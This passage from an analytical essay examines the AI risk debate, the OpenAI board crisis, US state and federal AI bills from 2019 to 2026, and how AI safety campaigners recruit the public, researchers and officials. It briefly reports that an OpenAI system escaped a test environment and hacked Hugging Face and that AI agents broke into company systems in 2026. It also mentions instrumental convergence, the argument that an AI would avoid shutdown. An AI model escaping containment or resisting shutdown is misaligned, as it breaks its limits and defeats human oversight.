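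Fortune (2023) accused Andreessen of attacking straw men and asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine. The pause letter had indeed exempted most AI research. Still, a pause on the most capable general models could delay medical uses of them, and the people who die because of a delay are easy to overlook. A rough calculation shows what is at stake. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month delay would cost 3 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, a pause would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.04 percentage points:

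3 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.0004

If two people care equally about saving lives, but one thinks a pause would reduce the risk by a full percentage point and the other thinks it would achieve nothing, the first should support it and the second should oppose it. Calling opponents murderers hides that the two sides disagree about how much a pause would reduce the risk.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors with ties to effective altruism, left the board. So did the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed his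 mind.

Prospect and many other commentators presented the crisis as a contest between "doomers" on the board and accelerationists. Altman fits that story badly, since he had signed the extinction statement six months earlier. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, denied that the board had acted over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, attributed the board's decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety did matter, because it was one of the things the board could not oversee without honest information.

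Many of the employees who revolted liked Altman or feared the company would collapse, and they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, so their revolt doesn't show that they were accelerationists. Even so, the crisis hardened both camps. Many accelerationists concluded that effective altruists would wreck a successful company for their beliefs, while many safety advocates concluded that a nonprofit board could not restrain a company against the wishes of its staff and investors.

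### Facts, values or loyalty?

*Why They Disagree*, a study first released in December 2025 and later extended, used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. Human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and found nothing invented. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the pair settled their other differences. On existential risk, 7,477 pairs had at least one point of conflict. The table shows how often each type of premise came up and how often it was at the root of a disagreement.

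| Type of premise | Share of premises (%) | Share of root disagreements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (how things work) | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| Forecasts | 10.7 | 25.7 |
| Facts | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| Values | 16.6 | 11.1 |

Causes and forecasts together account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, values for about a ninth, and definitions for the rest. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to fix problems as they appear, whereas Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance if a system were beyond their control. On AI companions, by contrast, about a third of the disagreements are over values, such as whether a friendship with a machine is worth having.

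These results fit the calculation about the pause, but they come from long, mostly friendly interviews. Fridman has interviewed Yudkowsky, Andreessen and Verdon but few AI ethics critics, so the study is a better guide to the dispute between safety advocates and accelerationists than to the one over the pause letter. Speakers may also leave their values unstated, which the researchers tried to allow for by using the models to infer unstated premises.

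The study can't measure group loyalty because it records the reasons people give for their views, not how they came to hold those views. An investor in AI companies may find gradual progress more plausible because it suits the investment, and a safety researcher may find catastrophe more plausible because their colleagues do. In the climate debate, people's beliefs about the facts shifted with their party and the proposed remedy, so a disagreement over forecasts can come from group loyalty.

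Better manners alone would probably not remove the disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues asked 22 forecasters and experts to work out together why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved far towards the other. Either honest differences in judgment or loyalty to a camp could explain this. The reaction to Altman's dismissal is clearer evidence of loyalty, because many people assigned the two sides to camps before they knew why the board had acted.

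## Hostile framing and AI legislation, 2019 to 2026

Hardly any American state legislators belonged to a camp in the AI risk debate when they passed their first AI laws between 2019 and 2022. Neither party had a settled position on AI, and few legislators would have known the term "doomer". Their debates give a rough picture of AI lawmaking before the hostility of later years.

### Early state laws

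Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how a new subject becomes a partisan one. They surveyed state legislators and followed the passage of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, looking for four possible triggers of partisanship:

- **Problem definition.** A bill against racial bias in software brings up an old party dispute, while a bill against secret software may not.
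- **Policy tool.** Republicans object more to formal regulation than to a duty to inform people.
- **Stakeholders.** A contest between business groups and civil rights groups tells legislators of each party whom to support.
- **Policy area.** A bill about policing or insurance inherits the quarrels that the parties already have there.

The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received 129 replies from 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. The table shows the percentage of each party's respondents who gave each answer.

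| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 |
| Would support a privacy law | 70 | 61 |
| Risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh benefits | 28 | 31 |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67 | 38 |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh benefits | 51 | 18 |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65 | 29 |

These percentages come from only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap of less than about 17 points could easily be chance. The last three gaps are large enough to take seriously. The first three rows are consistent with either agreement or a moderate difference between the parties. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also be unusually interested in it.

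The laws themselves are better evidence. In 2019 Idaho regulated software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. The first draft required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents replied that the bias was speculative or didn't exist. The sponsor, a Republican, then dropped that requirement and argued that people should at least be able to see inside the "black box". The bill passed unanimously. It also had the support of the American Bail Coalition, a well-organized trade group for companies that insure bail and lose business when courts release people without it.

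In 2019, Illinois passed a law that required employers to notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess their video interviews. Both parties supported it. A 2021 amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and of the people they hired. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms set insurance associations against civil rights and consumer groups and passed on party lines. A year later the state passed a stricter measure, which paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and schools, and some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance bill supported it. All six academics who testified were in favour, while the technology's developers had only two witnesses. Including schools also kept the bill from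 becoming another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", placing an issue in whichever policy area offers the best chance of agreement.

None of the four triggers is an insult, and Illinois legislators began to divide when a bill required more of businesses, with no sign that either side had started calling the other malicious. Some of the earlier agreement may have been shallow, because a Republican could support a notification rule to head off a stronger one while a Democrat supported it as a first step towards one. The study covers only four enacted laws, so it can't show how often partisanship stopped a bill. But its account of why the early bills succeeded suggests that concrete duties, organized AI developers, and public disagreement among experts would make later ones harder to pass.

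### Two California bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024 with support from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the statement on extinction risk from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill on the same subject.

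| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish reports on new models, report serious incidents |
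| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
| Drafting | Wiener and safety groups, with amendments after companies objected | Wiener, drawing on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed the bill |
| OpenAI and Meta | Opposed the bill | Did not endorse the bill, but welcomed the law after Newsom signed it |

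SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that used $1 billion of computing, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

Much of the public argument over SB 1047 was about penalties it did not contain. In mid-2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator and others warned that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this false. The bill then required developers to certify certain facts to a state agency under penalty of perjury, which means knowingly swearing to something untrue. Critics could still reasonably worry about how a prosecutor would read a vague safety standard. In August the legislature removed the perjury clause, the proposed agency, and much of the state's power to sue before any harm occurred.

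Another dispute was over the bill's "kill switch". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI, because developers would stop sharing models that they might later have to switch off. By then the requirement covered only models under the developer's own control. Lovely calls Li's claim false in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. He reports that a letter from Democratic members of Congress and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, both cited the article prominently without mentioning that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI company backed by Andreessen's firm. Li's broader worry was harder to dismiss, since a company that could be liable for what others did with its model might well decide not to release it.

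Opponents made the same kind of accusation against supporters. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tested AI models for safety, and critics said he stood to profit from mandatory audits. He gave up his stake. Many supporters treated the opposition as corporate greed, and Lovely's title attributes the veto to the power of large technology companies. Nearly all the main politicians involved were Democrats, so the hostility was between the bill's supporters and opponents, not between parties.

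### What tone can explain

The campaign against SB 1047 did not persuade the legislature, which passed the bill by a wide margin. If rhetoric affected the outcome, it did so through Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he criticized it for singling out the largest and most expensive models, arguing that smaller ones used in sensitive settings could be just as dangerous. That can't be his whole reason, because he later signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models. Twelve days before the veto, he told a technology conference he was worried about a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. Li had made the same argument, though Newsom had probably heard it from many people. His remark is the best evidence that disputed claims influenced the outcome.

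But a misleading claim about a bill is different from demonization. Newsom could have believed that SB 1047 threatened open-source AI while thinking well of everyone who wrote it. If that belief was mistaken, courtesy would not have corrected it, though a clearer bill or an earlier amendment might have.

The differences in content explain more. SB 53 left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the general duty of care. The largest developers had already published safety frameworks, so the law mostly obliged them to do what they had promised. The drafting process also gave Li and other academics a stake in the result. Newsom asked them to advise him after the veto, and their group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiener then expanded SB 53 along those lines. The academics' role resembled that of the academic witnesses in Colorado,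 and it made the bill harder to call a doomer project.

Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice group with roots in effective altruism, that he was "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" who feared that governments would lock in a bad arrangement too early. Between the two bills, AI companies released "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and their abilities impressed him. SB 53 was also weaker than SB 1047. The new evidence and the weaker bill were enough to change his position, even though the opposing camps were no friendlier to each other.

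The tone of the SB 53 debate was milder, at least among the companies. Leicht writes in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that accelerationists "ultimately shrugged and accepted" the bill. The mild tone looks more like a result of the bill's content than a cause of its success, since companies rarely fight hard against a law that places few burdens on them. Testing whether tone affects a bill's success would require a polite debate about a bill as strict as SB 1047, which California has not had.

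### The 2025 moratorium

While California was working on SB 53, Congress nearly made it unenforceable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. This was a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters argued that without it, a start-up selling software nationwide would have to follow fifty sets of rules, and a few large states could in effect regulate the whole industry without a vote from anyone elsewhere. Opponents objected that Congress was removing the states' rules without replacing them.

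On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates how much senators agreed. A compromise between two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, had collapsed the day before, and once the measure was certain to fail, even Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it.

Republican opposition was nonetheless real. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes a letter that Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, signed with 16 other governors. The governors praised the budget bill and Trump's vision of "American AI dominance", but refused to give up their power to protect their citizens. Senator Josh Hawley had been among the first to say that Congress should burn the proposal to the ground. Negative polarization can't explain this opposition, because the Republicans' own president supported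 the measure.

AI safety advocates also fought the moratorium, but they don't deserve most of the credit for defeating it. Compact's *How Trump Can Save the Future*, an opinion article, attributes the victory to a movement that had already won dozens of state laws on social media, smartphones and pornography. Leicht's explanation is compatible with this. Child safety groups, trade unions and safety advocates all wanted different laws, and a ban on state legislation threatened all of them. Groups that distrust each other can cooperate to block something, but agreeing on what to pass is harder because each has to give up something it wants.

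### Sacks and Clark

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his hopes and fears for AI. He wrote that advanced AI was more like a mysterious creature than a predictable machine, and that he was deeply afraid. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

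Regulatory capture means that an industry or company bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks was making Andreessen's argument about "bootleggers", but he named Anthropic as the bootlegger. Clark replied on the same site that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and convinced it that a federal standard was needed. He offered to work with Sacks on one. A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

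The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 was designed to crush small competitors, but a weaker one to the complaint about state laws in general, since Anthropic had also opposed the moratorium and other states could pass laws without such an exemption. Sacks could have made that complaint without accusing Clark of faking his fear. The accusation turned a dispute about the cost of state laws, which evidence could help settle, into one about Clark's private beliefs, which nobody else can check.

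The exchange worsened Anthropic's relations with the administration, but no law clearly changed because of it. Newsom had already signed SB 53. The administration had wanted to override state laws since at least the spring, so its actions that winter can be explained without Sacks's post.

### The executive order and New York's RAISE Act

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to pass preemption of state AI laws. They tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so the order worked indirectly. It created a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration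 considered onerous, and called for a federal bill to replace them. Its proposals for that bill left some subjects to the states, including child safety.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that month anyway. The legislature had passed it in June with support from both parties. The industry's political spending later targeted the congressional campaign of one of its sponsors, Alex Bores. The original bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed after the sponsors agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. The final law requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

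New York ended up with roughly the same kind of law as California. The RAISE Act attracted much less national attention than SB 1047 before it passed, but Governor Hochul, a Democrat who worried about a major industry, still cut it down to transparency and reporting. The similarity suggests that companies' interests and governors' caution limit these laws even without a very hostile public debate. The comparison is imperfect because by December 2025 Hochul could copy an existing law, and a new political group with more than $100 million had promised to oppose politicians who supported strict rules.

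### Does negative polarization rule out compromise?

The most direct claim that hostility damages AI policy came from Ball (2025), writing in October for the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye*. He thought AI policy was "negatively polarizing" between accelerationists and "safetyists", his word for AI safety advocates. In his view, this made productive political compromise impossible and led each camp to watch only the other. Safety advocates obsessed over accelerationist super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, while accelerationists fretted about SB 53, which Ball considered fairly harmless and in many ways good. He thought the defenders of the status quo, who usually drive politics, carried on unnoticed.

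SB 53 does not fit the first claim well, because Newsom had signed it a few weeks earlier with Anthropic's endorsement and Ball's approval. Congress had also passed one AI law that year, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and only two members of the House voted against it. It had little to do with the quarrel between the camps, roughly as Jacobson and colleagues would predict for a bill that addressed a shared problem and threatened few powerful interests.

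State laws point the same way. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI bills that had become law by September 2025, and 136 of them, or 62 percent, were in states that Trump had won. The group presented this as proof that AI laws are not a Democratic project. Since Trump won 31 of the 50 states, which is also 62 percent, the figures work out as follows:

136 ÷ 31 ≈ 4.4 laws per Trump state

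83 ÷ 19 ≈ 4.4 laws per other state

States of both kinds passed AI laws at the same rate. However, the count does not distinguish strong laws from weak ones. The Consumer Federation itself says that most AI bills are not substantive or apply only to particular sectors, and it cites Ball's own estimate that only a few dozen of more than 1,000 proposed bills were real regulation. As in the early cases, legislators of both parties could agree on modest measures, but the count doesn't show whether they would agree on strict ones.

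It does give some support to Ball's second claim. Two hundred laws are too many for either camp to follow closely while it argues about one or two. The moratorium is another example, since the Republican representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she voted for the budget bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. But that bill was about a thousand pages long, and legislators also overlook provisions on uncontroversial subjects. Showing that polarization was the reason would require comparing how much attention such laws received in places where the camps were more and less hostile.

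### The deal that almost fits

Leicht built on Ball's first claim by proposing that the camps trade broad preemption of state laws for strict but narrow federal rules on the most advanced models. He thought copying SB 53 into federal law would not be enough to persuade safety advocates, so the deal would need something like light testing before release. He wanted the first talks to be private because, if the deal fell apart after safety advocates had shown themselves willing to negotiate, their allies in child safety groups and unions would punish them. Hostility could plausibly block coordination in this way even when both sides prefer a deal, because people who are seen negotiating with opponents lose allies.

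He also thought time was short. He expected that as voters began to care about AI, politicians would turn to jobs and children, and both old camps would become marginal. Safety advocates were counting on public anger to strengthen them, but he thought it would mostly produce laws that did nothing about catastrophic risks.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill with much the same structure as Leicht's deal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would have overridden state rules on the development of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them. A document from Trahan's office said the bill would have "federalized" the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, whose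 legislators had just passed theirs. Roll Call notes that the bill's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and other groups immediately attacked the preemption.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, the California Democrat Scott Peters, had signed the congressional letter against SB 1047 in 2024, which suggests that part of the opposition to that bill was about who should regulate AI rather than whether anyone should. According to a press release on Capitol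 Releases, the revision narrowed the preemption of state law, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group, moved from opposing the draft to endorsing the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was less satisfied and published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Compromise was possible, at least on paper. Six legislators from two parties agreed on rules stricter than SB 53, and at least one opponent changed its position when the text changed. People who oppose a proposal only because of who supports it would not behave this way.

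### Congress at the end of 2026

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September. That month, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws. These terms went beyond SB 1047, which gave no agency the power to approve or refuse a release. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before, though they might not act quickly. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

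Hostility between the AI camps was only one obstacle to legislation, and probably not the largest. Trump repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes how a leading House Democrat undercut the bipartisan draft within days of its release, while a panel of House Democrats was considering which AI policies to take up if the party won the November elections. A party that expects to have more power in January has a good reason to reject a compromise in June, even if it feels no hostility toward the people offering it. Preemption also made delay attractive, because states could keep passing laws in the meantime.

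Democrats did win control of Congress. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that the outgoing Republican Congress had mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it. The deal that Ball and Leicht wanted had therefore not become law, and California, New York and Illinois still had the country's main rules on advanced models. The incoming majority planned bills on independent testing, companies' liability for harm and electricity prices near data centres. Chuck Schumer, who expected to lead the Senate, named electricity among his priorities. His focus on electricity fits Leicht's forecast that everyday concerns would overtake the old argument, but Trahan's plan for independent evaluation of the leading models does not. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026)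 does not fit the forecast either, since it linked the party's plans in December to the summer's unauthorized cyberattacks and to fears that AI could escape human control.

Any such bill will still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, up to 290 representatives and 67 senators. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025. Either way, they will need Republican votes or a president who decides that a veto would hurt him more than the rules would.

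## Recruitment to AI safety, 2023 to 2026

Politicians are more likely to risk a fight over AI rules when voters care about the issue, and governments need people who can write and enforce those rules. AI safety advocates therefore try to recruit members of the public into campaigns, researchers into safety work, and specialists into government and company posts. Language that wins over one of these groups may put off another. The evidence on the public comes from experiments and polls, several of them run by people who campaign on AI. The evidence on researchers and officials consists of a few surveys and many anecdotes.

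### Which dangers move the public

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which had earlier studied the M25 blockade, ran a preregistered test of 11 arguments about the harms of AI on 3,467 British adults. According to the lab's own account in Waging Nonviolence, *The data center fight is going global* (2026), environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, while job losses ranked much lower and human extinction came last.

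*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, gives some of the scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The essay doesn't explain how the lab built this scale, but the scores are probably relative to the top harm, since it scored 100. If so, a wide gap on the scale could reflect a small gap in behaviour, and a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers everyone, whichever harm they read about.

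If the lab divided the participants equally and each read about a single harm, every argument had about 315 readers. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Arguments with similar scores could easily swap ranks if the trial were repeated, though the extinction argument would be less likely to overtake the environmental one.

The lab's researchers have connections to people who campaign on these issues, and their article urges readers to fight data centres. One of the lab's funders, the Climate Emergency Fund, has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organizing around data centres and AI. A finding that environmental harm moves people most is convenient for the researchers, the campaigners and the funder. Their interests don't explain the extinction result as easily. When it asked for money on the funding website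 Manifund, the lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately, and most of those campaigners probably didn't want their main argument to come last.

An American test had a similar result for extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 people to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The environment wasn't one of the themes, so the test can't confirm the British result for it. Because the method only ranks the messages against each other, it can't show whether the weakest would work better than no message, or whether the strongest would lead anyone to act.

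Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The nuclear freeze campaign, which also warned of mass death, is a counterexample. They answer that many people in the 1980s remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is plausible, but their experiment tested the messages and not these explanations for how people respond to them.

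They too have a goal beyond research. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and their paper recommends mobilizing people around everyday concerns to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. It found that 60 percent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs, but people ranked AI low among the world's problems. Sources disagree about whether fear of losing control of AI has fallen. The essay with the trial scores, citing the foundation, reports a drop from 67 to 36 percent in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues write that such concern has held steady at around 60 percent in various polls. Differences in question wording could explain the gap.

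### When a warning becomes believable

In the summer of 2026, a real incident changed how some people responded to warnings about catastrophe. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups run by the research firm Engagious, in which American conservatives and liberals turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

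For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's AI had escaped a test environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect", including on people who had dismissed such dangers as scaremongering.

The result is consistent with the climate research, in which the messenger mattered as much as the message. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Its summary omits the number of participants and their scores. Engagious was also looking for a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", and it wrote the opposing script that participants found weak.

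All these tests measured reactions to a message rather than recruitment. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared such reactions with action. In late 2024, some of its 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy saw an invented political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. The pessimistic version increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. But politicizing the subject did not mobilize people overall, and the optimistic and balanced versions reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent followed the link to Change.org and did so.

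The British trial's signing rate may have been much higher only because its petition was easier to reach. Behaviour outside surveys is also hard to compare. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, with a small town in Pennsylvania. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a local data centre. However, signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and the residents were opposing a specific building.

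### Alarm and blame

A warning that AI could destroy jobs or kill people doesn't have to blame anyone. Casting people as villains adds the claim that they are knowingly causing the danger. The British trial offers indirect evidence that blame moves people to act, because anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, and people are usually angry at someone. But the researchers did not assign anger at random, so people who were already inclined to act may have been angrier to begin with.

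The closest British test of messages that assign blame is in *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups, a survey of 2,774 adults and dial tests of five policy messages. The most persuasive messages named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without a named actor or a plan did well while people were listening, but lost support on reflection and divided listeners by party. In the survey, reining in the power of technology billionaires was the only framing of regulation that appealed to both Green voters on the left and Reform UK voters on the right.

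In this result, a shared opponent brought together voters who agree on little else, so hostility between the public and the industry might reduce division between the parties. But naming who is responsible isn't the same as demonizing them, and the best messages also offered a remedy, which may have been what people liked.

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by Blue Rose Research, an American firm that works for Democrats, comes closer to testing demonization. It combines experiments on more than 1,000 short political videos. Populist videos about AI raised support for the Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In a sample script, the narrator accuses opponents of lying and says, "They work for the bots." But the script also includes promises of a guaranteed job, free health care and protection from losing one's home. Viewers could have responded to any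 of these, and supporting the Democrats is different from joining a campaign for AI safety.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* gives nearly opposite advice. It recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. Each group's advice could be right for its own goal, since FrameWorks wants to build understanding and Blue Rose wants to win votes. None of these studies changed only the accusation while keeping the warning and the remedy the same.

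### Researchers

The number of people working on AI safety grew quickly while insults between the camps became common. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field on the forum LessWrong, estimated that about 400 people worked on it full-time in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Hostility did not stop recruitment, but it may have slowed it. ChatGPT's success, new funding and well-paid jobs at AI companies all attracted people over the same period, which could have hidden such an effect.

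Surveys suggest that many AI researchers outside AI safety are sympathetic to the field. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and about 70 percent thought safety research should have a higher priority. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. This basic argument for worrying about AI holds that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may therefore keep more researchers away than dislike of the people who make them, although neither survey measured the effect of a label such as "doomer".

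The style of an argument probably matters too. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave introductions to AI risk to about 30 machine learning researchers, who tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field to more philosophical ones. The study was small and did not test the effect of insults. In the public tests, by contrast, vivid stories and named culprits did well. Nobody seems to have tested the same message on both voters and AI developers.

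Some people evidently think the labels are harmful. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", although the company had many early ties to that movement. She may have been describing her views, but after the collapse of FTX and the OpenAI board crisis, a company also had practical reasons to avoid the association.

### Government posts

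The best-known British appointment suggests that voicing alarm about AI could help a candidate. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like AI". Two months later the government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and hired researchers from leading companies. Ministers wanted someone who took extreme risks seriously, and Hogarth also knew the industry.

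The effective altruist label caused more trouble in Washington. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, from anonymous sources, that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new US AI Safety Institute. Christiano had helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, but the critics objected to his links with effective altruism. The government appointed him head of AI safety the following month. Politico had made a broader accusation in October 2023, that congressional staff on fellowships funded by a major effective altruist donor formed a network that was steering lawmakers' attention towards extinction risk.

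By 2025 even the word "safety" had become less welcome. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, and the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both governments were also changing the institutes' priorities.

These cases are anecdotes, not a representative sample. Newspapers report disputes over prominent candidates, but there is no public record of people whom employers quietly pass over or who never apply because they expect hostility. It is therefore impossible to say how many posts safety advocates have missed out on or gained because of the label.

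### Working with AI companies

Safety advocates also disagree about whether their recruits should work for AI companies. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. He cited OpenAI's conduct, including agreements that had stopped former employees from criticizing it, and doubted that a new recruit could change the company. 80,000 Hours continued to list some safety and security jobs there. A safety researcher inside a company can improve its systems and warn others about problems, but can also make the company look more responsible than it is.

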